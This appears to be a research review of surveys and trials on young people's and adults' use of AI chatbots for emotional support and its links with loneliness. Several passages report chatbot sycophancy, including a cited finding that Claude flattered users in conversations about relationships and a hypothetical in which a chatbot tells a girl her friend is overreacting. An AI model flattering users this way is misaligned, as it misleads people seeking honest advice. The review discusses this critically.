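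Sampling error, the variation that comes from surveying only some teenagers, is too small to explain the largest disagreements, such as 12% versus 38%. Pew's margin of 3.3 percentage points applies to results near 50%. For a result of 12%, the margin is closer to 2 points, so the range is about 10 to 14%.

### Differences between groups of teenagers

In Pew's survey, 12% of teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, but the share varied widely by ethnicity. It was 21% among Black teenagers, 13% among Hispanic teenagers and 8% among White teenagers. Pew surveyed only 279 Black teenagers, so their figure could be off by around 6 points either way, but the gap between Black and White teenagers is too large to be explained by chance.

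Common Sense Media similarly found that, among children who used AI, about half of Black and Latino children had practiced conversations or social skills with it, compared with 35% of White children.

Surveys disagree about how chatbot use differs between boys and girls. RAND found that the odds of seeking mental health advice from a chatbot were about twice as high for female participants as for male participants. Pew found that boys and girls generally used chatbots for the same kinds of tasks. In the Digital Wellness Lab's American sample, boys were more likely than girls to socialize with chatbots and express feelings to them.

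RAND asked about using chatbots when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which may explain some of this. If girls report these feelings more often, they have more occasions to answer yes. The lab asked about expressing thoughts and feelings of any kind, and 42% of its American boys used chatbots daily, compared with 30% of girls. RAND's result is the better guide to who seeks help when upset, because its sample represents the whole country, but it doesn't show that girls talk to chatbots more about personal matters in general.

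### Whether use is growing

RAND has the clearest evidence of change. Its figure rose from 13.1% to 19.2%, an increase of 6.1 percentage points. RAND describes this as a rise of more than 40%, measured relative to the initial 13.1%.

We can check whether chance could have produced the increase by comparing it with its standard error, the typical size of the random error in the difference. For one survey, the standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who said yes and n is the number of people surveyed. The November survey had 1,009 participants, so its standard error was about 1.2 percentage points. If the earlier survey had about a thousand, its standard error was about 1.1 points. The standard error of the difference is then √(1.2² + 1.1²), or about 1.6 points.

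The increase is almost four times the standard error, and chance would very rarely produce a difference that large. But the formula assumes that every participant counts equally, and RAND weighted its answers, which usually makes results less precise. If weighting doubled the variance, the standard error would be about 2.3 points, and the increase would still be more than two and a half times as large. The true rise would then plausibly be between about 1.5 and 10.5 points.

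Sampling error is therefore an unlikely explanation for the rise, but a change in method could explain it. The two surveys used different panels, the second being RAND's American Youth Panel. If members of that panel were already more inclined to use chatbots or to talk about their mental health, the figure would have risen even if young people in general had not changed. RAND calls the earlier survey only "similar", so the questions may also have differed.

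Other evidence makes it likely that some of the growth is real. About half of the American chatbot users in the Digital Wellness Lab's survey were fairly new to chatbots, with only 47% having used them for a year or more. As more teenagers start using chatbots, more of them have the chance to turn to one for emotional support. The size of the increase is less certain than its direction, and a third survey using the same panel and questions as the second would help measure it.

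Common Sense Media's two surveys don't show a trend because they measured different things. The 72% in 2025 is the share who had tried a broadly defined companion, while the 32% in 2026 is the share who had discussed feelings or problems with AI. The nonprofit plans to repeat the 2026 survey with new groups of children, and those results should be much easier to compare if it keeps the wording. Pew can also track changes from its 12% if it asks teenagers the same question again.

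### Teenagers outside the United States

In the Digital Wellness Lab's survey, about a third of chatbot users in both Brazil and the United States often expressed their thoughts and feelings to chatbots, and about a third often socialized with them. In France the figures were 14% and 13%.

French teenagers needed a parent's consent to take part, while American teenagers could consent for themselves. This requirement may have kept some heavier users out of the French sample. But Brazilian teenagers needed a parent's consent too, and they reported more than twice as much of this use as the French, so the requirement can't be the main reason the French figure is lower. The number of private-school pupils in the Brazilian sample is a bigger concern, as is the 58% share of participants who lived in major capitals. Teenagers in small towns may use chatbots quite differently.

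In Gallup's survey, almost 40% of young people in Brazil used AI daily, compared with about 20% in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Those three countries also had the lowest interest in AI of the 16 surveyed, so Gallup's 33% figure for companionship may well be too high for young Americans or Britons.

The 33% is also far above the 7% of American adults under 30 who told Pew that they use chatbots for companionship. Differences between countries can explain some of the gap, and the context of the question may explain more. Gallup's *Boston Children's Hospital* describes the research as a study of how young people build and maintain friendships online and in person. People may be more likely to think of a chatbot as company after a series of questions about friends than after questions about homework and news.

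Gallup's 33% figure for companionship may differ from the share of all young people in the 16 countries surveyed. Век describes Gallup's results on human friendship as averages across countries. If Gallup calculated the companionship figure the same way and gave each country equal weight, young people in Poland would affect it as much as those in the United States, which has roughly nine times as many people. The 33% would then describe a typical country in the survey, and the share of all young people could be higher or lower.

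## What teenagers say about their reasons, their experience and whom they tell

Teenagers most often say they use AI companions for fun. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, reported in full in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), 30% of companion users said they found it entertaining and 28% were curious about the technology. Reasons that suggest a need for support were less common: 18% wanted advice, 17% liked that companions were always available, 14% said companions don't judge them, and 12% could say things they wouldn't tell friends or family. Fewer than one in ten said a companion made them feel less lonely.

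These answers come from everyone who had used a companion, under a definition broad enough to include ChatGPT. A teenager who tried a companion once counts the same as one who talks to Replika every night. Users could pick up to three reasons, but the percentages add up to only 146, so they picked about 1.5 on average. Many may just have wanted to see what it was like.

The list also left out the wish not to burden anyone, a reason young people give when they can answer in their own words.

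### Young people's own accounts

Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 people aged 14 to 22. Some regularly used chatbots to cope with their feelings, and others were firmly against it. Thirty interviews can show the kinds of reasons people have but not how common each is. Many of the fullest accounts also came from young adults rather than teenagers.

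One young adult used to tell a friend about problems with a partner. Then the friend went through a breakup and no longer wanted to hear about conflicts, so the young adult switched to a chatbot out of respect. Another said, "You don't want to trauma dump all over your friends, obviously." Neither described having no friends. But Hopelab also cites research suggesting that talking through problems, even sad ones, can strengthen a friendship, so both people may miss out when one tries to spare the other.

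Others wanted to avoid judgment. A teenage girl asked chatbots questions about her body because no one else was involved. Several people worried that a person might use their secrets against them, and one felt safe because "You can just delete a ChatGPT log". Deleting may not be enough, though. Robb and Mann note that in June 2025 Character.AI's terms gave the company a perpetual license to use what people wrote, even if they later deleted their accounts.

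In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 71% of children correctly said that chatbots might use what people tell them to train or improve the AI. Perhaps they worry less about a company keeping what they say than about a classmate repeating it.

Freedom from judgment can't be the only attraction, though. In the Digital Wellness Lab's survey, Bickham and colleagues found that at least three-quarters of American and French teenagers said a chatbot they often used was nonjudgmental, compared with 47% of Brazilians. Yet Brazilian teenagers expressed their feelings to chatbots about as often as Americans did, and far more often than the French.

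Chatbots are also available when other people are asleep. At four in the morning, one young woman asked a chatbot how to manage stress and got a grounding exercise, which uses the senses to bring attention back to the present. Another user got so used to instant replies that they started to feel irritated when friends were slow to answer.

Some felt a chatbot understood them better than the people around them. A young Black woman told ChatGPT about racial slights because she thought her white best friend wouldn't understand. A young man preferred it to therapy because it replied as if it had been through the same thing, though he also said "it knows what you want to hear".

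Teenagers also turned to chatbots for concrete advice. One boy was nervous before a soccer game because his team's best player was injured. His father told him to focus on the game, which didn't help much. A chatbot suggested several ways to calm down, and he felt better after trying them.

Advice about a conflict is harder to check. One young woman thought the people around her might take her side, so she asked ChatGPT whether she was in the wrong. But ChatGPT had only her version of events, and Anthropic found that its chatbot, Claude, was especially likely to be sycophantic in conversations about relationships. A teenage girl in the interviews saw the danger in something that always agrees: "why would you go talk to somebody who might disagree with you?"

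### Satisfaction, discomfort and feeling understood

In the 2025 survey, 67% of teenage respondents said conversations with AI companions were less satisfying than those with real-life friends, including 47% who said they were much less satisfying. Another 21% found them about the same, and 10% found them more satisfying.

The combined 31% is a share of all teenagers, including the 28% who had never used a companion and could only guess. If all of those non-users rated companions below friends, then about 43% of users found companions at least as satisfying. If non-users answered as users did, the figure for users is 31%. The true figure for users is probably between the two.

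Robb and Mann also found that 80% of AI companion users spent more time with friends than with AI companions, while 6% did the opposite. A third had chosen an AI companion over a real person to discuss something important, but about half of those had done so only once or twice.

Common Sense Media found a similar pattern in its 2026 survey, in which 56% of children said they would go first to a trusted adult about their feelings or personal problems, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. Of the children who used AI, 37% had discussed such things with it, so a chatbot seems to be an extra place to talk for most of those who had done so. A chatbot was the first choice of 16% of the children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, but of only 2% of those who rated it at 9 or 10.

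A fair number of teenage companion users have had bad experiences, but usually not often. In 2025, 34% of companion users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. This had happened once or twice for 19% of users and frequently for 6%. The question could cover a sexual message, bad advice or a remark that seemed too human.

A year later, 17% of the children who had used chatbots reported that one had said or shown them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. This question was narrower and covered younger children and chatbots of every kind, so the lower figure doesn't show that chatbots had become safer. Both figures may also leave out harmful conversations, because teenagers don't always recognize inappropriate content as a problem, as Robb and Mann point out.

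Some children sometimes feel that AI understands them better than most people do. Of those who had discussed their feelings or problems with it, 25% said they felt this way, compared with 3% of AI users who had never discussed such things. Confiding in a chatbot may create this feeling, or children who feel misunderstood may be more likely to confide in one. The feeling was also more common among children who found it hard to make friends (22%) than among those who found it easy (8%).

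Bickham and colleagues found that 65% of Americans who used chatbots daily thought talking to one was easier or more comfortable than talking to a real person, compared with 36% of less frequent users. In the 2025 survey, fewer than one in ten companion users gave this as a reason for using them. People can agree with such a statement even if it has little to do with why they open the app.

### Why a helpfulness rating does not measure quality

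In RAND's survey, 92% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice said it was somewhat or very helpful. The researchers did not assess the quality of the advice, according to Psychiatric News' *One in Five Adolescents Uses Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026). RAND warns that the high rating may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users.

Suppose a girl has told other people a friend's secret, and the friend has stopped answering her messages. She asks ChatGPT whether she did anything wrong. It could say that her friend is overreacting and that she deserves better, or that her friend may feel betrayed and an apology might help. The flattering answer may well seem more helpful that night, but apologizing gives her a better chance of keeping the friend. People preferred flattering replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that ratings can favor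 flattery over better advice.

Ratings can also be high because people tend to ask for help when they feel worst. Panic about an exam usually fades after a few days, and someone who asked a chatbot for help in the meantime may credit it with the improvement because they can't know how they would have felt without it.

Bickham and colleagues asked teenagers who had sought personal advice from a chatbot whether it helped. Among the Americans, 59% said it helped them make a more informed decision, 12% disagreed, and the rest were neutral. Of those who acted on the advice, 79% said their situation improved and 4% said it got worse. Among the French teenagers, only 37% found the advice useful for their decision, and 58% of those who followed it said their situation improved.

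An improved situation is more direct evidence that advice helped, but many quarrels end on their own. The people who follow advice are also likely to be those who already thought it sensible. Researchers could assess the quality of the advice by having clinicians grade chatbot and human replies without knowing which were which. They would need a randomized trial to find out whether it helps.

### Whom they tell

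McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. According to AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026), 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor. If those are shares of everyone who had sought advice, as seems likely, about 84% had not told a trusted adult.

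Young people who didn't mention their chatbot use to others may not have been hiding it. The survey included people up to age 21, and a college student has little reason to tell her parents every time she uses ChatGPT. Many people also look up a symptom or watch a video about anxiety without telling anyone. Without a similar question about those sources, we can't tell whether young people are more secretive about chatbots.

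Some teenagers turn to chatbots to avoid judgment. The Rithm Project surveyed 2,383 people aged 13 to 24 for a report on AI and relationships. Lee, a researcher there, told the education news site The 74 that she thinks young people don't feel they have permission to be their unfiltered selves around others, so they turn to AI, which affirms them.

In the Digital Wellness Lab's survey, more than seven in ten American teenagers who had asked a chatbot for personal advice had also asked a parent about the same topic. But teenagers can discuss a problem with a parent without mentioning the chatbot. If a chatbot tells a boy to send his ex one more message, his mother may talk with him about the breakup without learning of that advice, and so have no chance to correct it.

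Children also often don't tell an adult when a chatbot shows them something inappropriate. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 33% of those who had experienced this told a trusted adult the last time it happened, 53% did not, and 14% preferred not to say. These percentages come from only about 140 children, so the first two could each be off by roughly ten points. Some may have told a friend, which the question did not cover.

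### What parents know and accept

Parents underestimate how many teenagers use chatbots. McClain and colleagues found that 51% of parents thought their teenager used them, while 64% of teenagers said they did. Much of the gap may come from the 28% of parents who said they weren't sure. The survey also found that 42% of parents had never talked with their teenager about chatbots. Similarly, 44% of children in the 2026 Common Sense Media survey said no parent had talked to them about using AI safely.

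Parents' approval depends heavily on the purpose. In Pew's survey, 79% were OK with their teenager using a chatbot for finding information, 58% for schoolwork, 28% for casual conversation and 18% for emotional support or advice. Emotional support was the only use on Pew's list that a majority of parents (58%) opposed, and another 20% were unsure.

In the same survey, 12% of teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. These totals don't show how many of them had parents who accepted it. If teenagers' use were unrelated to their parents' views, about 58% of these users, or 7% of all teenagers, would have had parents who opposed it.

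Lower-income parents were more accepting of teenagers using chatbots for emotional support. In households earning less than $30,000 a year, 30% of parents were OK with it, compared with 16% in households earning $30,000 to $74,999 and 18% in those earning more. The cost of professional help may partly explain this, but Pew did not ask parents for their reasons. The lowest-income parents were not more accepting of chatbots in general, as 67% were OK with teenagers using them to search for information, compared with 83% in the highest income group. They were also less likely to have talked with their teenager about chatbots, at 43% compared with 56% in the highest income group.

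Among Black parents, 27% were OK with teenagers getting emotional support from chatbots, compared with 18% of Hispanic parents and 17% of White parents. Black teenagers were also the most likely to have used chatbots this way. Their parents may object less because they know more about it, or the teenagers may feel freer to do it because their parents don't mind.

### Where surveys disagree about boys and girls

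In RAND's survey, the odds of having asked a chatbot for mental health advice were about twice as high for female participants as for male participants. The Digital Wellness Lab's American results seem to show the opposite. Boys asked chatbots for personal advice more often than girls on every topic, including mental health, and 46% of boys agreed that a chatbot can serve as a friend, compared with 33% of girls.

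The results about friendship don't necessarily conflict with RAND's. A boy can believe that a chatbot could be a friend without ever confiding in one, and a girl who finds the idea ridiculous may still ask ChatGPT for help when she can't sleep.

The results about advice are harder to reconcile, but the two surveys measured different things. RAND counted everyone who had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice. The lab looked only at teenagers who had already used chatbots for personal advice and reported how often they asked for it. Suppose 24 of 100 girls and 13 of 100 boys have asked at least once, and five in each group ask often. The girls' odds of ever having asked are then about twice the boys', as in RAND's survey. But among those who have asked, 38% of the boys and 21% of the girls ask often, so the boys look like the heavier users.

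These numbers are invented, so they show only that both findings could be true. Differences between the two samples may also explain part of the disagreement.

The gender gap also reverses between surveys on social skills. In the lab's survey, 43% of boys and 32% of girls said chatbots help them build social skills. But among the companion users Robb and Mann surveyed, 45% of girls and 34% of boys said they had applied skills in real life that they had practiced with a companion. Boys may be more optimistic about chatbots in general, and girls may be more likely to apply what they practice.

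### Age and ethnicity

Older teenagers discuss their feelings with AI more often than younger ones, but they don't trust it more. In the 2025 survey, 20% of those aged 15 to 17 trusted AI companions' information or advice quite a bit or completely, compared with 27% of those aged 13 and 14. Experience may have made some of them warier. In the 2026 survey, 21% of chatbot users aged 16 and 17 had seen something inappropriate, compared with 13% of those aged 13 to 15. But the figure for ages 9 to 12 was 16%, so bad experiences don't increase steadily with age.

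RAND's data also suggest that, among young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice, those who are Black ask more regularly than those who are White. AJMC reports that their odds of asking at least monthly were 5.45 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 20.66). The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because the comparison rests on a small part of the sample.

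## Whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or follows from it

Young people who use AI frequently tend to be lonelier than those who rarely use it. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey of children aged 9 to 17, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 47% of weekly users, 44% of monthly users and 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. These figures cover all kinds of AI use, including homework help and search summaries, which means much of the use was not for companionship.

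Among children who used AI, 45% of those who felt lonely often or sometimes had discussed their feelings or problems with it, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. The gap was similar between children who found it hard to make friends (48%) and those who didn't find it hard at all (31%).

Kamilla Bonnesen and colleagues at the University of Ottawa analyzed surveys of 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12, uOttawa reports. About 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships. By the study's criteria, 57.7% of these students had serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the other students. Those who had asked a chatbot were also lonelier and felt they mattered less to other people. Gallup's survey of 16 countries likewise found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a companion, according to Gault.

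AI use is modestly linked to depression among adults. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found that daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The link also seems to depend on what people use AI for. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of young adults in which those who used AI for social and emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it for learning had less of both and were less lonely.

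Older adults in Guangzhou, China, showed the opposite pattern. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had little contact with other people. But among these users, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier. The participants were not a random sample, so the result may not hold for older people in the city generally.

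### Three possible explanations

Lonely people may turn to chatbots because they have nobody else to talk to. Chatbots may also make people lonelier, for instance by taking up evenings they would otherwise have spent with friends. Or something else may cause both. A boy whose family moves to a new city loses his friends and has more free evenings. He may then be lonely and chat with ChatGPT every night, even if the chatting hasn't made him lonelier.

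More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Loneliness may well lead some people to chatbots, since many young people already use their phones when they feel lonely. Gault reports that six in ten of the young people in Gallup's survey often or always scrolled through online content at such times.

There is also some evidence for other causes. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and built a statistical model that explained about half the variation in their loneliness. The amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. The factors that mattered included neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low), social network size and problematic use. But since the study included only regular users, it can't show whether they are lonelier than they would be without a chatbot.

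Researchers can adjust for other causes they have measured. In the Ontario survey, serious emotional problems were almost twice as common among students who used chatbots for emotional support as among those who didn't. After Bonnesen's team adjusted for demographics, loneliness, the sense of mattering and use of AI for schoolwork, the problems were 26% more common. These factors therefore statistically accounted for most of the original difference.

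Adjusting for loneliness may hide some of the harm chatbots cause, though. If chatbots made some students lonelier and the loneliness then made them depressed, the adjustment would remove that effect. It also can't account for other influences, such as a recent move or a divorce, if nobody asked about them. Bonnesen does not conclude that AI causes the students' problems. She thinks using it this way may be a sign that a young person needs more human support.

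### How repeated surveys test the order

A longitudinal study can check whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use and whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness. The simplest way to do this uses a pair of equations:

later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier chatbot use + other influences

later chatbot use = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier loneliness + other influences

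The numbers a and c measure how much people stay the same from one survey to the next. If b is positive, people who chat more tend to end up lonelier than people who started out equally lonely but chatted less. If d is positive, lonelier people tend to end up using chatbots more than less lonely people who started out with the same amount of use.

Suppose two women both rate their loneliness at 5 out of 10 in January. One never uses a chatbot and the other chats with one for five hours a week. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.1, earlier loneliness contributes 3 points to each woman's predicted score in May, and chatting adds half a point to the second woman's. Leaving out earlier loneliness would make the chatbot look more harmful than it is, because people who were already lonely in January would probably chat more and still be lonely in May.

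Lasting differences between people can still make b positive even if chatting has no effect. An anxious person, for example, may chat more and feel lonelier at every survey. Researchers therefore often test whether a person becomes lonelier than is usual for them after a period of chatting more than they normally do.

*Yes Social Media Might Be Making Kids Depressed* (2025) describes a similar study of social media by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who followed nearly 12,000 children for three years from the age of 9 or 10. Increases in social media use predicted later increases in depressive symptoms, but increases in symptoms did not predict later increases in use. Chatbots may well have different effects from social media.

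Even this method can't rule out that an event between surveys, such as a breakup, led to both loneliness and chatbot use. A randomized trial avoids this problem. In one with 12,365 French adults, loneliness rose in the group that had to chat, Fortune (2026) reports.

### Adults in four countries over a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. They asked how much people used chatbots socially and measured loneliness in two ways.

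When emotional isolation was measured with a single question, the relationship ran in both directions. People who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size.

The other measure was a broader one of social connection. There was good evidence that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more (d in the equations), but using chatbots more did not significantly predict a loss of connection (b).

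Dunn explains the difference in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She sees social connection as part of a person's self-image, which she wouldn't expect chatbots to change, while emotional isolation changes more easily. A man who has spent most of the spring talking to Replika may feel more alone than he did in January and still think of himself as someone with good friends.

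Dunn's explanation is plausible, but the difference could also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. Testing two measures instead of one makes it more likely that researchers will find an effect that isn't real. The lack of a significant effect on social connection also doesn't rule one out, since a real effect may have been too small to detect.

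The study's evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use appeared on both measures, so it is stronger than the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness. Folk also warned against calling the relationship a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could be causing their chatbot use.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, uses Reddit posts instead of surveys. The researchers matched people who took up AI companions with similar people who didn't, and compared how each group's language changed over time. For example, if posts mentioning loneliness rose from 4 to 7 per hundred among companion users and from 4 to 5 in the comparison group, the extra increase among companion users would be 2 per hundred.

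After they started using companion apps, people wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts, but they also wrote more about relationships and expressed more grief and other emotions. Some may have become lonelier, and others may have become more used to putting their feelings into words. Matching also can't fully account for events such as a bereavement, which could lead someone both to download a companion app and to write sadder posts.

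### What Character.AI users wanted and how they felt

Stanford researchers surveyed 1,131 users of the companion app Character.AI, 244 of whom donated their chat transcripts, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). In *The Rise of AI Companions*, which is based on this survey, about 12% of users named companionship as their main reason for using the app. Yet more than 80% of the donated chat sessions were mainly about seeking emotional or social support.

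People may well underestimate how much support they seek from a chatbot, especially if they opened the app for fun. But the 12% is a share of people and the 80% is a share of sessions, so someone who chats every night counts for much more in the second figure. The sessions also came only from the fifth of participants who were willing to share their transcripts. The researchers used AI tools to analyze the chats, and such tools could mistake a tearful scene in a role-play for a user's own request for comfort.

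The link between heavier use and well-being depended on who was using the app and why, although heavier use at first appeared to go with higher well-being. Users who chatted intensely and felt proud of it or found it meaningful tended to score well. Among people with small offline social networks, however, heavier use went with lower well-being, and the link was strongest for those who used the app mainly for companionship.

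People who were more willing to share sensitive information with their chatbots tended to have lower well-being. Stanford HAI notes that opening up to other people is usually associated with higher well-being. One possible reason for the difference is that a chatbot can't share anything of its own in return. But the sensitive topics included emotional distress, substance use and suicidal thoughts, and people who are already struggling have more of these to talk about.

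Yutong Zhang, one of the researchers, compares AI companionship to a "social snack" that relieves loneliness for a while but doesn't provide what people need in the long term. That could be right, but a one-time survey can't show it. Someone with few friends may have felt bad long before they started using Character.AI, and using it may have made them feel neither better nor worse.

### Following Character.AI users for a year

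Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) partly address this problem in *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. They measured well-being with six questions on life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support from others.

People who used Character.AI intensely at the start were more likely to be using it a year later. They also tended to use it more for companionship and share more personal information. The measure of intensity included time spent, pride in using chatbots and how sorry people would be to lose them. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

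How intensely people used Character.AI at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later, once the researchers had accounted for earlier well-being and use at follow-up. They did find a small indirect link through use at follow-up. People whose use was one standard deviation above average at the start were, on average, 0.42 standard deviations above average in use at follow-up, and each additional standard deviation of use at follow-up was associated with 0.08 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives about −0.03 standard deviations, which would be about a twentieth of a point on the seven-point life satisfaction question.

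The second step in that calculation compares use and well-being measured at the same time. People may have felt worse because they were still using Character.AI heavily, or kept using it heavily because they felt worse. The results can't be used to tell which, because the model had no equation testing whether low well-being at the start led to more use later. Zhang and colleagues also estimated use at points between the two surveys, and the link with well-being weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start. We would expect this if most of the link came from how people felt and behaved at follow-up.

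The researchers think chatbots lower well-being partly by reducing the time users spend with other people. At follow-up, heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the first survey didn't measure time spent with others, so we can't tell whether heavy users had cut back on that time or had always spent less.

### What losing most of the participants does to the result

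Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 743 (63%) did not complete the second. Roughly 700 of them had stopped using Prolific, the website used to recruit them, so the researchers could no longer contact them. About nine in ten of the people they could still contact took part again.

The people who dropped out weren't a random subset, so losing them could bias the results as well as make them less precise. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation of more intense use at the start, and about 27% lower for each standard deviation of higher well-being. People who used Character.AI heavily and felt well were therefore especially likely to drop out. Their absence makes heavy use look worse than it is if they stayed well, and better than it is if they later became unhappy.

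The loss of participants also makes the two surveys' average scores hard to compare. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among everyone in the first survey and 4.41 among those who returned. Less happy people were more likely to return, so the average could have fallen over the year even if nobody had changed.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with a Heckman correction. They used each person's answers in the first survey and record on Prolific to estimate their chance of returning. They then calculated φ(z)/Φ(z), where z is the person's score in the model of who returned, φ is the height of the bell curve at z and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. This ratio is about 1.0 for someone with a 37% chance of returning and 0.35 for someone with an 80% chance. Adding it to the equations lets researchers account for some of the ways people who returned despite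 low odds may be unusual.

Correcting for missing participants made little difference to the results for well-being, which is somewhat reassuring, but the correction depends on a good model of who returns. Someone who left Prolific after finding a full-time job may also have become happier and had less time for Character.AI, which couldn't have been predicted from the first survey. The study is useful evidence that heavy users tend to remain so, but its evidence that chatbots reduce well-being is much weaker because of the missing participants and the timing of the measurements.

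### Students and adolescents

Some students may become less lonely but more nervous around people when they feel supported by a chatbot. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times over a short period. Those who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social interaction, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

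The benefit was larger and the risk smaller for students who had more support from other people at the start. This fits the Stanford finding that heavy use was associated with lower well-being among people with small social networks. However, the student survey measured how supported students felt by a chatbot rather than how much they used it, so a student who chatted for hours but found it useless would score low.

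There is much less long-term evidence about younger adolescents. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes one study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. That supports the idea that distress comes before dependence. Ordinary chatbot use could have different effects, and one study in one country can't rule out harm to a smaller group.

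Psychologist Anne Maheux and her team at the University of North Carolina are following adolescents over time to find out which digital risks affect them, according to UNC's *Ask a Professor* (2025). Her research covers generative AI and other digital media. If the team measures loneliness and chatbot use at every stage, it could run the same two-way test on adolescents that Folk and Dunn ran on adults.

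## What happens when people are assigned to talk to a chatbot every day

People usually feel less lonely right after talking to a chatbot, but the relief doesn't seem to accumulate. In trials that lasted at least two weeks and had a comparison group without a chatbot task, people assigned to chat every day ended up no better off than the comparison group. In the largest of these trials, they ended up lonelier.

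Random assignment accounts for outside events that surveys can't rule out, but the result still depends on when researchers ask about loneliness and what the comparison group does during the study.

### Relief right after a conversation

The most encouraging results come from short conversations. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube.

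The team then had people talk to a chatbot every day for a week and rate their loneliness before and after each session. One participant described the sessions as 15 minutes of talking about whatever came to mind. Over the week, loneliness averaged 36.6 points before a session and about 7.6 points less, a drop of roughly a fifth, after it.

That drop probably overstates what the chatbot did, because someone who rates their loneliness, chats and then rates it again can guess what answer the researchers want. A comparison with the control group is fairer. On most days the people who had just chatted were significantly less lonely than the controls, though on day 3 the difference was small enough to be chance. De Freitas and colleagues also found that participants had underestimated how much the chatbot would help, so they weren't simply reporting what they had expected to feel.

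The gain from each session also shrank as the week went on. People may have been less lonely when they started the later sessions, or the novelty may have worn off, but a week is too short to tell which.

### Three weeks of chatting or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. Word games are a sensible comparison because they take the same time and involve typing at a screen, but offer no company. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on participants' social lives.

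A trial this small could easily miss a real effect. Researchers usually measure effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores spread. In a typical bell-shaped spread, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. With n people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations.

With 183 people split evenly, that comes to about 0.41. Asking people the same questions at the start makes a trial somewhat more sensitive, but Guingrich and Graziano could still have missed a benefit or harm of 0.1 or 0.2.

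Participants with a stronger wish for social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human said it had a bigger impact on their relationships. But the researchers didn't assign participants to see the chatbot as human, so this part of the study has the same weakness as an ordinary survey.

### Texting a chatbot or another student

*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether texting a chatbot reduces loneliness in the first semester of university, when many students have left their friends behind. For two weeks, some of the 296 participants texted Sam, a chatbot built to behave like an ideal supportive friend. Others texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and a third group wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day.

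Only the students who texted another student became less lonely over the two weeks, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that those who texted Sam, the chatbot, ended up as lonely as those who kept a journal.

Yet students' negative mood did ease for a while right after they chatted with Sam, much as it did for students who texted a person. This agrees with what De Freitas and colleagues found. A chatbot can thus make someone feel better on fourteen separate evenings without changing how lonely they are at the end.

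Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. Students were more likely to reply in kind to a person than to the chatbot. Sam doesn't take exams, so a student has no reason to reassure it before a midterm or ask the next day how it went, as she could with a classmate.

Another, simpler explanation is that the human pairs met in person at the start, as Metko notes in a summary of the study for the newsletter BrainPost. Students in these pairs gained an acquaintance on their own campus whom they could meet again, as well as someone to text. They were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended. A fairer test of the conversation itself would pair students who never meet, or have everyone meet someone and then text only Sam.

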